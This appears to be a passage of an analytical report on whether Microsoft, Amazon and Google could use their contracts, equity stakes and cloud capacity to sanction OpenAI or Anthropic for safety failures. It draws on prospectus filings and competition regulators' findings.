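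The phrase can mean that Microsoft must put safeguards around any such model it uses, or that OpenAI may hold a model back until safeguards exist. Both readings limit what Microsoft may do with OpenAI's technology, and neither lets Microsoft suspend or penalise OpenAI when OpenAI's own safeguards fail. If the condition is a sanction at all, it is OpenAI's to use, much as the original AGI clause was.

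Two other October terms could serve safety or commercial interests, and OpenAI gave no safety reason for either. One allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they "meet requisite capability criteria". These criteria might protect the public from models that are too powerful, but they might equally protect Microsoft from free competitors to the models it sells. The other term limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology. This limit could protect OpenAI from a rival.

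The April 2026 list has no safety condition, and its description of the licence omits the guardrails. The guardrails may remain in force, since the companies presented the April agreement as an amendment and did not say that they had withdrawn the wording. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft wrote of their "shared commitment to safety" when they announced the non-binding memorandum that preceded the October deal, but their short public statement set no terms.

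These announcements are summaries, and the full contracts may include other terms. Cloud companies commonly reserve the right to suspend customers who break the law or endanger the provider's systems, and Microsoft may have such a clause with OpenAI. Without one, Microsoft would have to defend a suspension in court against a customer with a $250 billion contract. The only known reference to safety in the terms concerns Microsoft's own conduct, so its lawyers would probably advise it to delay a model instead.

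## Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon first agreed to invest in Anthropic in 2023, four years after Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. The two partnerships are similar, but Microsoft has a long-term licence to OpenAI's models and collects a percentage of OpenAI's own sales, while Amazon and Anthropic have announced no such terms. Amazon gains mainly from its stake in Anthropic, which is now worth about twenty times what Amazon paid. It also earns money by renting computing capacity to Anthropic and selling Claude to AWS customers for a fee.

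### The deals of 2023, 2024 and April 2026

In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and a second agreement in 2024 raised the total to $8 billion. Amazon paid in stages through convertible notes. The notes convert to shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the lower price, a $1,000 note becomes 478 shares, which were worth almost $40,000 at the $83 price of Anthropic's public offering in November 2026.

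The companies announced a much larger deal in April 2026. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of new computing capacity. It expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Amazon paid $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones". AWS also agreed to offer its customers the whole Claude Platform, Anthropic's own developer tools, through their existing accounts. Anthropic described AWS as its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads".

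Critics call such deals circular because the cloud company's investment comes back to it as payment for computing. Under the April terms, Amazon would receive at least four dollars for every dollar it invested, but it would have to build and run the data centres to earn that money.

Press accounts of Amazon's total investment in Anthropic differ, mostly because they stop counting at different dates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) uses figures from Amazon's quarterly report that add up to $18 billion: $8 billion in convertible notes, then two $5 billion purchases of non-voting preferred stock between April and June 2026. Amazon counted the second purchase against the $20 billion it had offered in April, which left $15 billion. Anthropic's share prospectus also gives the $18 billion and $15 billion figures. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*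 gives $13 billion, which leaves out the second purchase.

### The share listing and the prospectus

The fullest public source on the partnership is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, not including Amazon, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offer price.

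Anthropic's sales depend heavily on its cloud partners. Customers who bought Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Azure accounted for 48% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

Anthropic's fees to channel partners, which include the three clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the clouds received all of that increase, they kept about a third of the $7.8 billion their customers paid, well above the 20% in the invented insurance example. Their share is lower if other resellers received some of the increase. Either way, a partner that stopped selling Claude would give up a substantial margin.

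If that happened, Anthropic could offer to directly bill customers who come through the clouds, because it signs its own contracts with them (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, citing the prospectus). But companies like the insurer in that example might not want to approve another supplier.

Anthropic has spread its spending on computing more widely than its sales. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. These are the largest commitments to named suppliers.

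| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Largely cancellable at 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
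| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033; Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |

The three clouds' minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Some press reports have wrongly put the figure for the three clouds alone at $750 billion. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and other providers, but even with this, the sum would be at most $426 billion. The $518 billion figure in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* covered six partners and came from a confidential draft that Anthropic has since revised.

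Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is about an eighth of its total commitments, which is modest for a "primary" provider. Its minimum commitment to Google is larger and covers a shorter period. In Emerson's terms, Anthropic is reducing its dependence by finding other suppliers, and it has gone further than OpenAI had when Microsoft was its exclusive host.

Anthropic warned investors about relying on companies that are at once "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", which can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. It also warned that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to computing. Lawyers list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning is poor evidence that any partner is considering termination. The point about prices is more specific, because a cloud company that sells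 Claude knows roughly which customers pay for it, how much they use and what discount they get, all of which would help it sell a competing model.

### What the AWS contract requires

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036 or pay the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract and does not fix the breach.

Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS averages $11 billion a year, which *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts at about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. The whole commitment equals about 19% of AWS's backlog of roughly $578 billion, whereas OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025. Amazon therefore depends much less on Anthropic as a cloud customer than Microsoft does on OpenAI.

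A minimum commitment also affects how a developer handles safety problems. If Anthropic paused training or withdrew a model to fix a fault, its revenue would fall, but it would still owe Amazon the same minimum. Anthropic must pay its suppliers a total of $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue.

A pause is a realistic possibility. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of AI-driven "dramatically accelerated progress", which would trigger extra safety rules. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models and not to bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The AWS contract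 is one source of business pressure, although Anthropic has enough cash to withstand it for a time.

The published accounts of the contract describe Anthropic's right to cancel but not when Amazon may stop serving Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists by type the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its prospectus. The list includes financing agreements with AWS but no contract for cloud services, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. No public source appears to establish whether Amazon may suspend the service, how much notice it would have to give, or whether a safety breach would be enough. Amazon may well have kept the general right to suspend that cloud companies write into their standard terms, but a customer of this size could have negotiated it away.

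Amazon has a strong reason not to act without such a right. If it shut off Anthropic's machines and refused to restore them, it would very probably commit the material breach that lets Anthropic cancel. If Anthropic cancelled, Amazon would lose the unpaid part of the $110 billion, which in the first years is nearly all of it. But Amazon might end a stoppage of a few days, and so fix the breach, before Anthropic could cancel. A threat of a short stoppage could therefore be believable although illegal, as with the printing press in Klein and colleagues' example.

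Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, works differently. Either side could end it with 90 days' notice without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX could therefore threaten to leave over a safety breach, or anything else, without risking a lawsuit for breaking the contract. In exchange, it gave up the certainty of a long contract and let Anthropic leave on the same terms.

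### A stake without a vote

Amazon holds non-voting shares in Anthropic and has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon therefore cannot vote for safer or more profitable policies. If it sells its shares, they become ordinary voting shares.

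The companies also limited Amazon's stake to 12%, a cap that Amazon can waive. In the amendment of 17 November, Anthropic said that Amazon would own 14.7% after the listing and that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported both facts without reconciling them. The two percentages are probably based on different share counts. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion including those it may still have to issue, for instance to employees. Amazon's 14.7% of the smaller total is about 11% of the larger one.

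Amazon would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its remaining notes. Before the listing it held $6.2 billion of notes convertible into 1.84 billion shares, and it has converted only some of them. The shares it could get for the notes are worth more than $150 billion at the offer price. Although the notes are loans, they would protect little of that value if Anthropic failed, because in a bankruptcy Amazon could probably claim little more than the billions it had lent.

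The value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic has risen quickly. Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. In June, Fortune (2026) put the stake at about $74 billion, based on a company filing from April. By 30 September, Amazon carried it on its books at $238.7 billion, made up of $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in preferred stock. That is $221 billion more than Amazon had invested and more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend on AWS over ten years.

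Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same date, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Neither company had a market price to go by. At the $83 offer price, the notes would have been worth about $153 billion, so even Amazon's estimate turned out to be slightly low. Anthropic has to record each rise in the notes' value as a loss because it owes the holder something more valuable. These non-cash charges came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and account for most of its $104 billion net loss.

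The accounting matters to the people who would decide on a sanction. A fall in OpenAI's value might not show in Microsoft's accounts for a long time, but Amazon revalues its Anthropic notes every quarter, and Anthropic's share price has been public since November. Amazon's managers would have to explain a fall in Anthropic's value to shareholders within weeks.

In early December 2026 Amazon's stake in Anthropic, with all its notes converted, was worth $386 billion, or nearly 14% of Amazon's own market value, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* (2026). If Amazon stopped hosting Anthropic and Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, Amazon would lose almost $39 billion on paper. That equals three and a half years of Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS, and AWS keeps only part of those payments as profit. The stake is by far the largest part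 of what leaving would cost Amazon. A fall of a tenth is probably a cautious guess, since Anthropic would have just lost its main host.

Amazon could reduce this exposure by selling its shares before it acts, but like other large holders, it agreed not to sell most of them for up to 365 days after the pricing on 18 November. It could not easily borrow against them either, since a lender that took them as security would have to accept the same restriction. Amazon could use the money, since its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for new buildings and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026. It also raised $136 billion in debt in the first nine months of 2026. Even after the restriction ends, selling over three billion shares would take a long time, and investors would probably guess that something was wrong.

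Amazon could also threaten to withhold money it has promised. The remaining $15 billion comes in $5 billion instalments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a specified amount of computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the capacity figures when it filed the agreement, and none of the known conditions concerns safety. If Anthropic met a capacity milestone just after a safety breach, Amazon would apparently still have to pay. Refusing would do Anthropic little harm anyway, because one instalment is less than 4% of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, and it has since raised about $105 billion more. The threat would have been much stronger in 2023, when $4 billion was a large sum for Anthropic.

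### Trainium and Project Rainier

Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by April 2026. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results. To get the most out of them, engineers write the lowest layers of the software for one particular chip's memory, number formats and connections. Anthropic told investors that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

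Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs and on processors from Nvidia and AMD, as well as on Amazon's Trainium. Its prospectus describes managing them all as "a single, fungible pool". Because Anthropic has software for each kind of chip, it can move some work from one cloud to another within days, but it cannot move a million chips' worth unless another provider has that much free capacity.

Anthropic's third-quarter results give an idea of what spare capacity costs. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue rose by 47%. It attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. The short-term capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic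 bought this capacity to grow, and chose when to buy it. If it had to replace Amazon in a hurry, sellers would know it had no choice and would presumably charge more.

Amazon has also committed itself to Anthropic. It built Project Rainier, a group of linked data centres for training and running Claude, which had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips when it opened. Amazon described it as the largest AI computing cluster in the world at the time. In Williamson's terms, the strength of this commitment depends on how easily Amazon could redeploy the cluster.

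Amazon's figures suggest that it could find other uses for at least some of the Trainium capacity Anthropic rents. More than 100,000 customers use Trainium chips, which also run most of the work on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. But Claude is one of the most popular model families on Bedrock, so some of that work would disappear with Anthropic. OpenAI, which also rents from AWS, might take some of the machines. Other developers would first have to adapt their software to Trainium, and few of them train models large enough to fill a cluster of this size.

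Amazon would also lose its most useful test customer if Anthropic left. Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design business, and their experience training Claude influences the design of the next generation of Trainium. The April contract extends to Trainium4, with an option on later generations. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, presented Anthropic's ten-year commitment as proof of the chips' progress. If Anthropic ended its use of Trainium, other potential buyers might conclude that the chips were at fault.

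Replacing Claude in Amazon's own products would be easier. Amazon uses Claude in several services for its business customers, but it also develops its own models and has been free to sell OpenAI's since April 2026. Unlike Microsoft, it has no right to keep using its partner's models after a break, so it would need these substitutes quickly. They would be enough for many customers, but Amazon would probably earn less from those who moved to Google or Microsoft to get Claude.

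Anthropic depends on Amazon for future capacity as well as for the machines it already uses. At least 4 of the 5 gigawatts in the April agreement were due after 2026. Amazon could express displeasure by delivering them slowly, and Anthropic would struggle to prove that a late data centre was a punishment, because construction, power connections and chip deliveries often run late. Amazon would also lose revenue, since it earns nothing from capacity it hasn't delivered. If Amazon never explained the delay, Anthropic would learn nothing about safety from it, because it couldn't tell whether the cause was displeasure or a shortage of electrical transformers.

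## Google and Anthropic

Google competes with Anthropic more directly than Amazon does. It uses its Gemini models in its search engine and sells them to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Yet Anthropic has promised to spend more with Google than with any other cloud company, and Google owns more than an eighth of Anthropic. If Anthropic lost customers, Google would gain some of them but lose money on nearly everything else it has at stake in the company.

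### From $300 million to $23 billion

Google first invested $300 million in Anthropic in 2023, when the company was worth about $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*. By 2025 Google had invested more than $3 billion and agreed to lend another $750 million through convertible debt. The size of its stake was secret until court documents revealed it that year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*. Google owned 14%, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. The US Justice Department had by then dropped a proposal to make Google sell the stake.

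In late April 2026, days after Amazon's latest deal, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic at once and up to $30 billion later. The deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although private trades in its shares implied about $1 trillion. Anthropic had also turned down venture capital offers that valued it at $800 billion or more. According to The Next Web, it preferred investors who could also supply computing capacity. If so, Anthropic in effect paid for some of that capacity by selling shares at a discount. When it listed in November, investors valued it at more than three times the April figure.

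Hindustan Times reported that by October, Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and had up to $20 billion left to pay. These figures fit the April terms only if Google had already paid $10 billion of the conditional $30 billion, so Anthropic probably met its early targets within six months.

Google also had an option, agreed in March, to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the listing price. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported that any money spent this way would reduce the remaining $20 billion. Google led the private share sale that accompanied the listing, and its stake rose from about 12.6% to 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. At the $83 offer price the stake was worth about $150 billion, and Google had paid between $23 billion and $33 billion for it.

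### TPU capacity and Broadcom

Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip designer. Anthropic announced a large increase in its TPU capacity in October 2025, and The Next Web reported that 1 gigawatt of it was due in 2026. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of the next generation of chips, starting in 2027, which The Next Web put at about 3.5 gigawatts.

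The investment deal later that month brought 5 gigawatts over five years, also from 2027, and possibly more if Anthropic needed it, according to DT Next's *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*. The Next Web counts this on top of the earlier 3.5 gigawatts. But Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* describes the second deal as an expansion of the first, so the 5 gigawatts may include the 3.5. Anthropic's total from Google is therefore between 6 and 9.5 gigawatts, compared with up to 5 from Amazon under the April agreement.

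Anthropic leases many of these chips from Broadcom instead of getting them through Google's cloud. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. On a $1 billion note, the higher rate would cost Anthropic a little over $40 million more in the first year. The higher rate is the sort of small, automatic penalty that Schelling recommended, but nothing published connects it with safety.

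Another group of investors finances TPUs for Anthropic at five American data centres. The investment firm Apollo set up a company that borrowed about $35 billion, bought the chips from Google and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google is a guarantor in the transaction as well as a supplier and an investor. It agreed to cover the lease payments at each site if the tenant failed to pay, The Straits Times reported in *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* (the headline is in Singapore dollars).

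These arrangements limit what Google could shut off. It controls the TPUs in its own cloud, but Broadcom or Apollo's company would have to agree to take back the leased ones. Anthropic can lose the Broadcom equipment only by defaulting on the lease, and a safety breach would hardly count as a default if Anthropic kept paying the rent. Google could still refuse to sell Anthropic the next generation of chips, and could perhaps withhold software updates for the existing ones, but either measure would take months to do much harm.

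### How Google's position differs from Amazon's

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimum commitment | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
| Average per year | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Stake after the listing | 13.7% | 14.7%, or 23.8% with all notes converted |
| Cap on the stake, which the partner can waive | 14.99% | 12% |
| Conditional funding not yet paid | $10 billion to $20 billion, depending on use of the option | $15 billion |
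| Condition for that funding | Revenue targets | Computing capacity |

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google was $114.5 billion in its October filing and $121.3 billion a week later, because the companies kept amending the contract through October, according to Sean. The average of $16.5 billion a year equals 28% of Google Cloud's 2025 sales of $58.7 billion. The share will be smaller if Google Cloud keeps growing, but Google would clearly notice the loss of such a customer.

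Google has less at risk than Amazon as an investor in Anthropic. At $78 a share, the top of Anthropic's initial price range, Google's stake equalled about 4% of the market value of its parent company, Alphabet, while Amazon's stake, with all notes converted, equalled nearly 10% of Amazon's market value. At the $111.50 opening price, Google's stake was worth about $200 billion. A 10% fall would cost Google $20 billion, about half of what Amazon would lose from the same fall at a similar share price.

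Google, like Amazon, cannot use its stake to change how Anthropic behaves. It also could not buy control the way General Motors did with Fisher Body. Even if it waived the 14.99% cap and bought more non-voting shares, Anthropic's founders would still hold a majority of the votes.

### Funding that depends on sales

When Google announced its investment in April, press reports said only that the later payments depended on performance targets. Exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus show that these are revenue targets, according to Rijo, but Anthropic blacked out the figures. US securities rules let a company withhold contract terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors.

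No published account of the agreement mentions a safety condition. The blacked-out passages could contain one, but Anthropic would have had good reason to publicise it, since it presents itself to investors as committed to safety.

Withholding an instalment is one of the few sanctions that a partner can define in advance and carry out with little harm to itself. Google and Anthropic agreed on a precise condition for payment, based on sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that Google owes $5 billion once Anthropic's quarterly revenue reaches $25 billion. Anthropic then finds that its new model too readily helps users break into computer networks. Releasing the model anyway would bring in $26 billion that quarter and trigger the instalment, while spending the quarter on repairs would bring in $23 billion and delay the payment. The sales target makes caution more expensive, as the minimum commitment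 does.

A revenue target indirectly penalizes safety failures that customers notice and care about, such as a model leaking their data, because customers leave a developer they no longer trust. But Anthropic might not lose any sales if its model helps a few users harm strangers. Google could instead have tied each payment to published safety test reports.

Like Amazon's instalments, Google's money is probably now too small to influence Anthropic much in either direction. Even the full $20 billion would increase the cash Anthropic held after the listing by less than a tenth.

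Anthropic might even prefer not to receive Google's later payments. If they buy shares at the April valuation, $10 billion would buy a holding worth roughly $30 billion at the listing price, and an unpaid instalment would mostly hurt Google. Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices in its exhibits, so it is unclear whether Google's price is fixed at that valuation.

### What Google would gain and lose by cutting Anthropic off

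In the invented insurance example, the cloud company made a $35 profit when a customer paid $100 for the developer's model, and would have made $65 if the customer had chosen the cloud company's own model. If Google stopped selling Claude, on those figures it would gain $30 from each customer who switched to Gemini and lose $35 from each who moved to another cloud to keep Claude. It would gain overall if more than about 54% switched to Gemini, not counting its stake in Anthropic.

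It is hard to say how many customers would have left Google Cloud if it had not sold Claude. In April 2026 Claude was ahead of Gemini at writing software, according to Google's internal assessments. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research lab, had set up what employees called a "strike team" to close the gap, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had warned about it himself, according to The Next Web. The gap may have narrowed since then. Cursor and Replit, which make programming tools and buy Claude through Google Cloud, would probably have moved to another cloud. An insurer that uses a model to summarise claims might well have accepted Gemini.

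Google's stake changes the calculation, because in the same example each customer who switches to Gemini reduces the value of a 10% stake by $160. Google would need more than five years of the extra $30 to make up that loss. The invented figures are close to the real ones. At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at about 16 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, less than the 20 times in the example, but Google owns more than the 10% in the example.

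Google as a whole would probably lose by refusing to sell Claude, even if most customers switched to Gemini. The managers responsible for Gemini might still favour refusing, because they are presumably judged on Gemini's sales and not on the value of Alphabet's investments.

If Google also stopped hosting Anthropic, it would lose the minimum payments, but it could reuse the machines faster than Amazon could. Google trains and runs Gemini on TPUs and is short of capacity. The Straits Times reported that it had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing from October 2026 to June 2029, a total of about $30 billion. Google could take over Anthropic's TPUs for its own work, whereas Amazon would have to find other companies willing to adapt their software to Trainium. Google's own products run on Gemini, so it would lose little by replacing Claude in them.

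However, if losing Google's cloud left Anthropic unable to pay its bills, Google might have to pay the leases it guaranteed. Anthropic's current reserves make this unlikely, but Google itself would be increasing the risk.

If Anthropic lost Google's machines, the effect would depend on which work it chose to give up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use. Anthropic could probably keep Claude running for customers by moving it to machines now used for research, since it has software for every kind of chip it rents, but it would have to postpone its next models. That delay would be expensive, and it would be a fitting penalty for a breach that involved training a dangerous model too quickly.

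Leaving would thus cost Google less than it would cost Amazon, which makes Google's threat to leave somewhat more believable. But Google would still lose billions of dollars a year in cloud revenue and probably $20 billion or more on its stake in Anthropic. Even if leaving cost Google little, the threat would deter breaches only if Anthropic expected to be left alone when it behaved well, and Google, as a rival, could profit from limiting Claude whether or not Anthropic had done anything wrong.

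Anthropic, its customers and any court would therefore have reason to doubt a safety explanation from Google unless it was based on a test that someone else had run. Google could also expect questions about whether Gemini would pass the same test.

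## What competition regulators found about the partners' control

The companies have published only summaries or heavily edited copies of their contracts. Competition regulators have seen more, because they can order companies to hand over confidential agreements and internal messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency, studied all three partnerships in 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the United Kingdom, examined each of them separately. Both looked at how much power a cloud company had over a developer that might otherwise compete with it. Neither asked whether a cloud company could punish a developer for unsafe conduct, but doing so would require much the same power.

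### The contracts that FTC staff read

The FTC sent orders to the five companies in January 2024 and collected documents until September. Its staff published their findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). To protect trade secrets, the staff blacked out many passages and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a given term, so readers often cannot tell which companies had it.

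At least one cloud company could advise its partner developer's managers, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Until July 2024, Microsoft could also send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board meetings. When it gave up this right, a spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that regular meetings would improve cooperation on "safety and security".

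A clause about product launches could have given a partner more power than any observer had. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. According to the staff, this meant in practice that it could not release a new model directly before launching it on the partner's cloud. The partner presumably wanted to stop the developer from saving its best products for its own customers. But if the partner had refused to launch a model that failed a safety test, the developer might have had to hold it back everywhere. The staff did not explain what happened if the partner itself caused the delay. The Azure-first rule that Microsoft and OpenAI adopted in 2026 is also unclear on this point.

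The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. One cloud company wrote internally that this carried little risk because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself if the developer defaulted. The hosting part of L, a partner's cost of leaving, was therefore probably small at the time. Anthropic had then committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google, according to press reports that the FTC staff collected. But its current minimum commitments are about 28 and 40 times as large, and other users for that much capacity would be much harder to find.

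The staff also found that some of the discounts the cloud companies gave the developers were significantly larger than certain discounts they advertised. The staff did not know what other large customers had negotiated in private. If the developers' discounts were unusual, the developers would have had more to lose by falling out with the cloud companies, as in Klein and colleagues' account of how future business deters cheating.

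Partners learned a great deal about the developers. At least one saw weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of the developer's models. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other's teams. The regulators' staff worried that cloud companies would use what they learned to build competing products. The same access could also help a partner notice a safety failure early, since an engineer who spends most of the week with a developer's team would probably hear if it skipped a test. If regulators restricted this access to protect competition, the partner would also lose that source of safety information.

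### Switching costs and the commissioners' disagreement

The staff warned that the partnerships could make it hard for a developer to change cloud companies. Minimum commitments and exclusivity clauses bound the developer to its partner, and its software was tied to custom chips. Cloud companies may also charge for moving data out. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure. A change to its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later, although it was far smaller then.

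The commission's chair, Lina Khan, said in an FTC press release that such partnerships could create lock-in, deprive start-ups of what they need to develop AI, and reveal sensitive information. Two other commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the staff's report but objected to its section on these risks. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation because the study was quick, covered only three partnerships and did not analyse their effect on competition. He advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism", but he thought the staff's description of the contracts was valuable. President Trump made him chairman of the FTC three days later.

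Both sides were partly right about switching. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added suppliers since then, which the staff thought the contracts might prevent. Either developer can now add a cloud company fairly easily, but leaving one would be very expensive because the developers' minimum commitments have grown enormously.

### The British test of material influence

British merger law recognises three levels of control. At the lowest, "material influence", an investor can significantly affect a company's policy, meaning its strategic direction and commercial aims. An investor with "de facto control" can determine that policy without a majority of the votes, and one with a controlling interest has full legal control. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control or moves it up from one to the next. It must usually act within four months. It can review the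 deal only if the target has a large enough UK turnover or the two companies have a combined share of at least a quarter of some UK market.

One company can influence another through votes, board seats or the other's dependence on it. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA gave the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the borrower followed a particular policy. The CMA applied the same reasoning to computing capacity, saying that a hosting contract can create material influence if the developer comes to depend on the supplier. It found no such dependence in Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral. Microsoft's loan would have converted into less than 1% of Mistral, and the contract had no exclusivity or lock-in terms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger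 Control*.

### The decisions on Amazon, Google and Microsoft

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that the companies were too small in the UK for it to review their deal (*Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). Press headlines reported this as a clearance, but the CMA reached no conclusion on whether Amazon had material influence, according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. The turnover threshold was £70 million at the time and has since risen to £100 million. If British customers provided even 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic passed the higher threshold in those six months alone. The CMA might therefore have to decide the question of influence if it looked at a new deal.

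In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat, and its convertible debt would turn into more non-voting shares. Under a private side letter, Google also had a right to consult Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA learned of this letter only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. It decided that the right gave Google little power, because other investors had similar rights and their interests might differ from Google's. It also found that most contact between the companies was technical, and saw no sign in their internal documents that Anthropic deferred to Google.

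Anthropic's other suppliers mattered as much as Google's shares in the company. The CMA observed that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its contracts to avoid depending on a single supplier. Anthropic used Amazon as its main cloud provider, sold Claude directly and through several channels, and raised money from many investors. None of its agreements with Google required it to get Google's consent for a course of action.

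The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped Sam Altman regain his job as chief executive. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA was too late to review the partnership on that basis, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had not, because OpenAI had found new investors, signed deals with other companies and obtained computing capacity elsewhere.

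Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI, and its influence came mostly from its control of OpenAI's computing capacity. Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements it could have appointed a director to OpenAI's non-profit board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. The CMA found that control of computing capacity gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". This control had already affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

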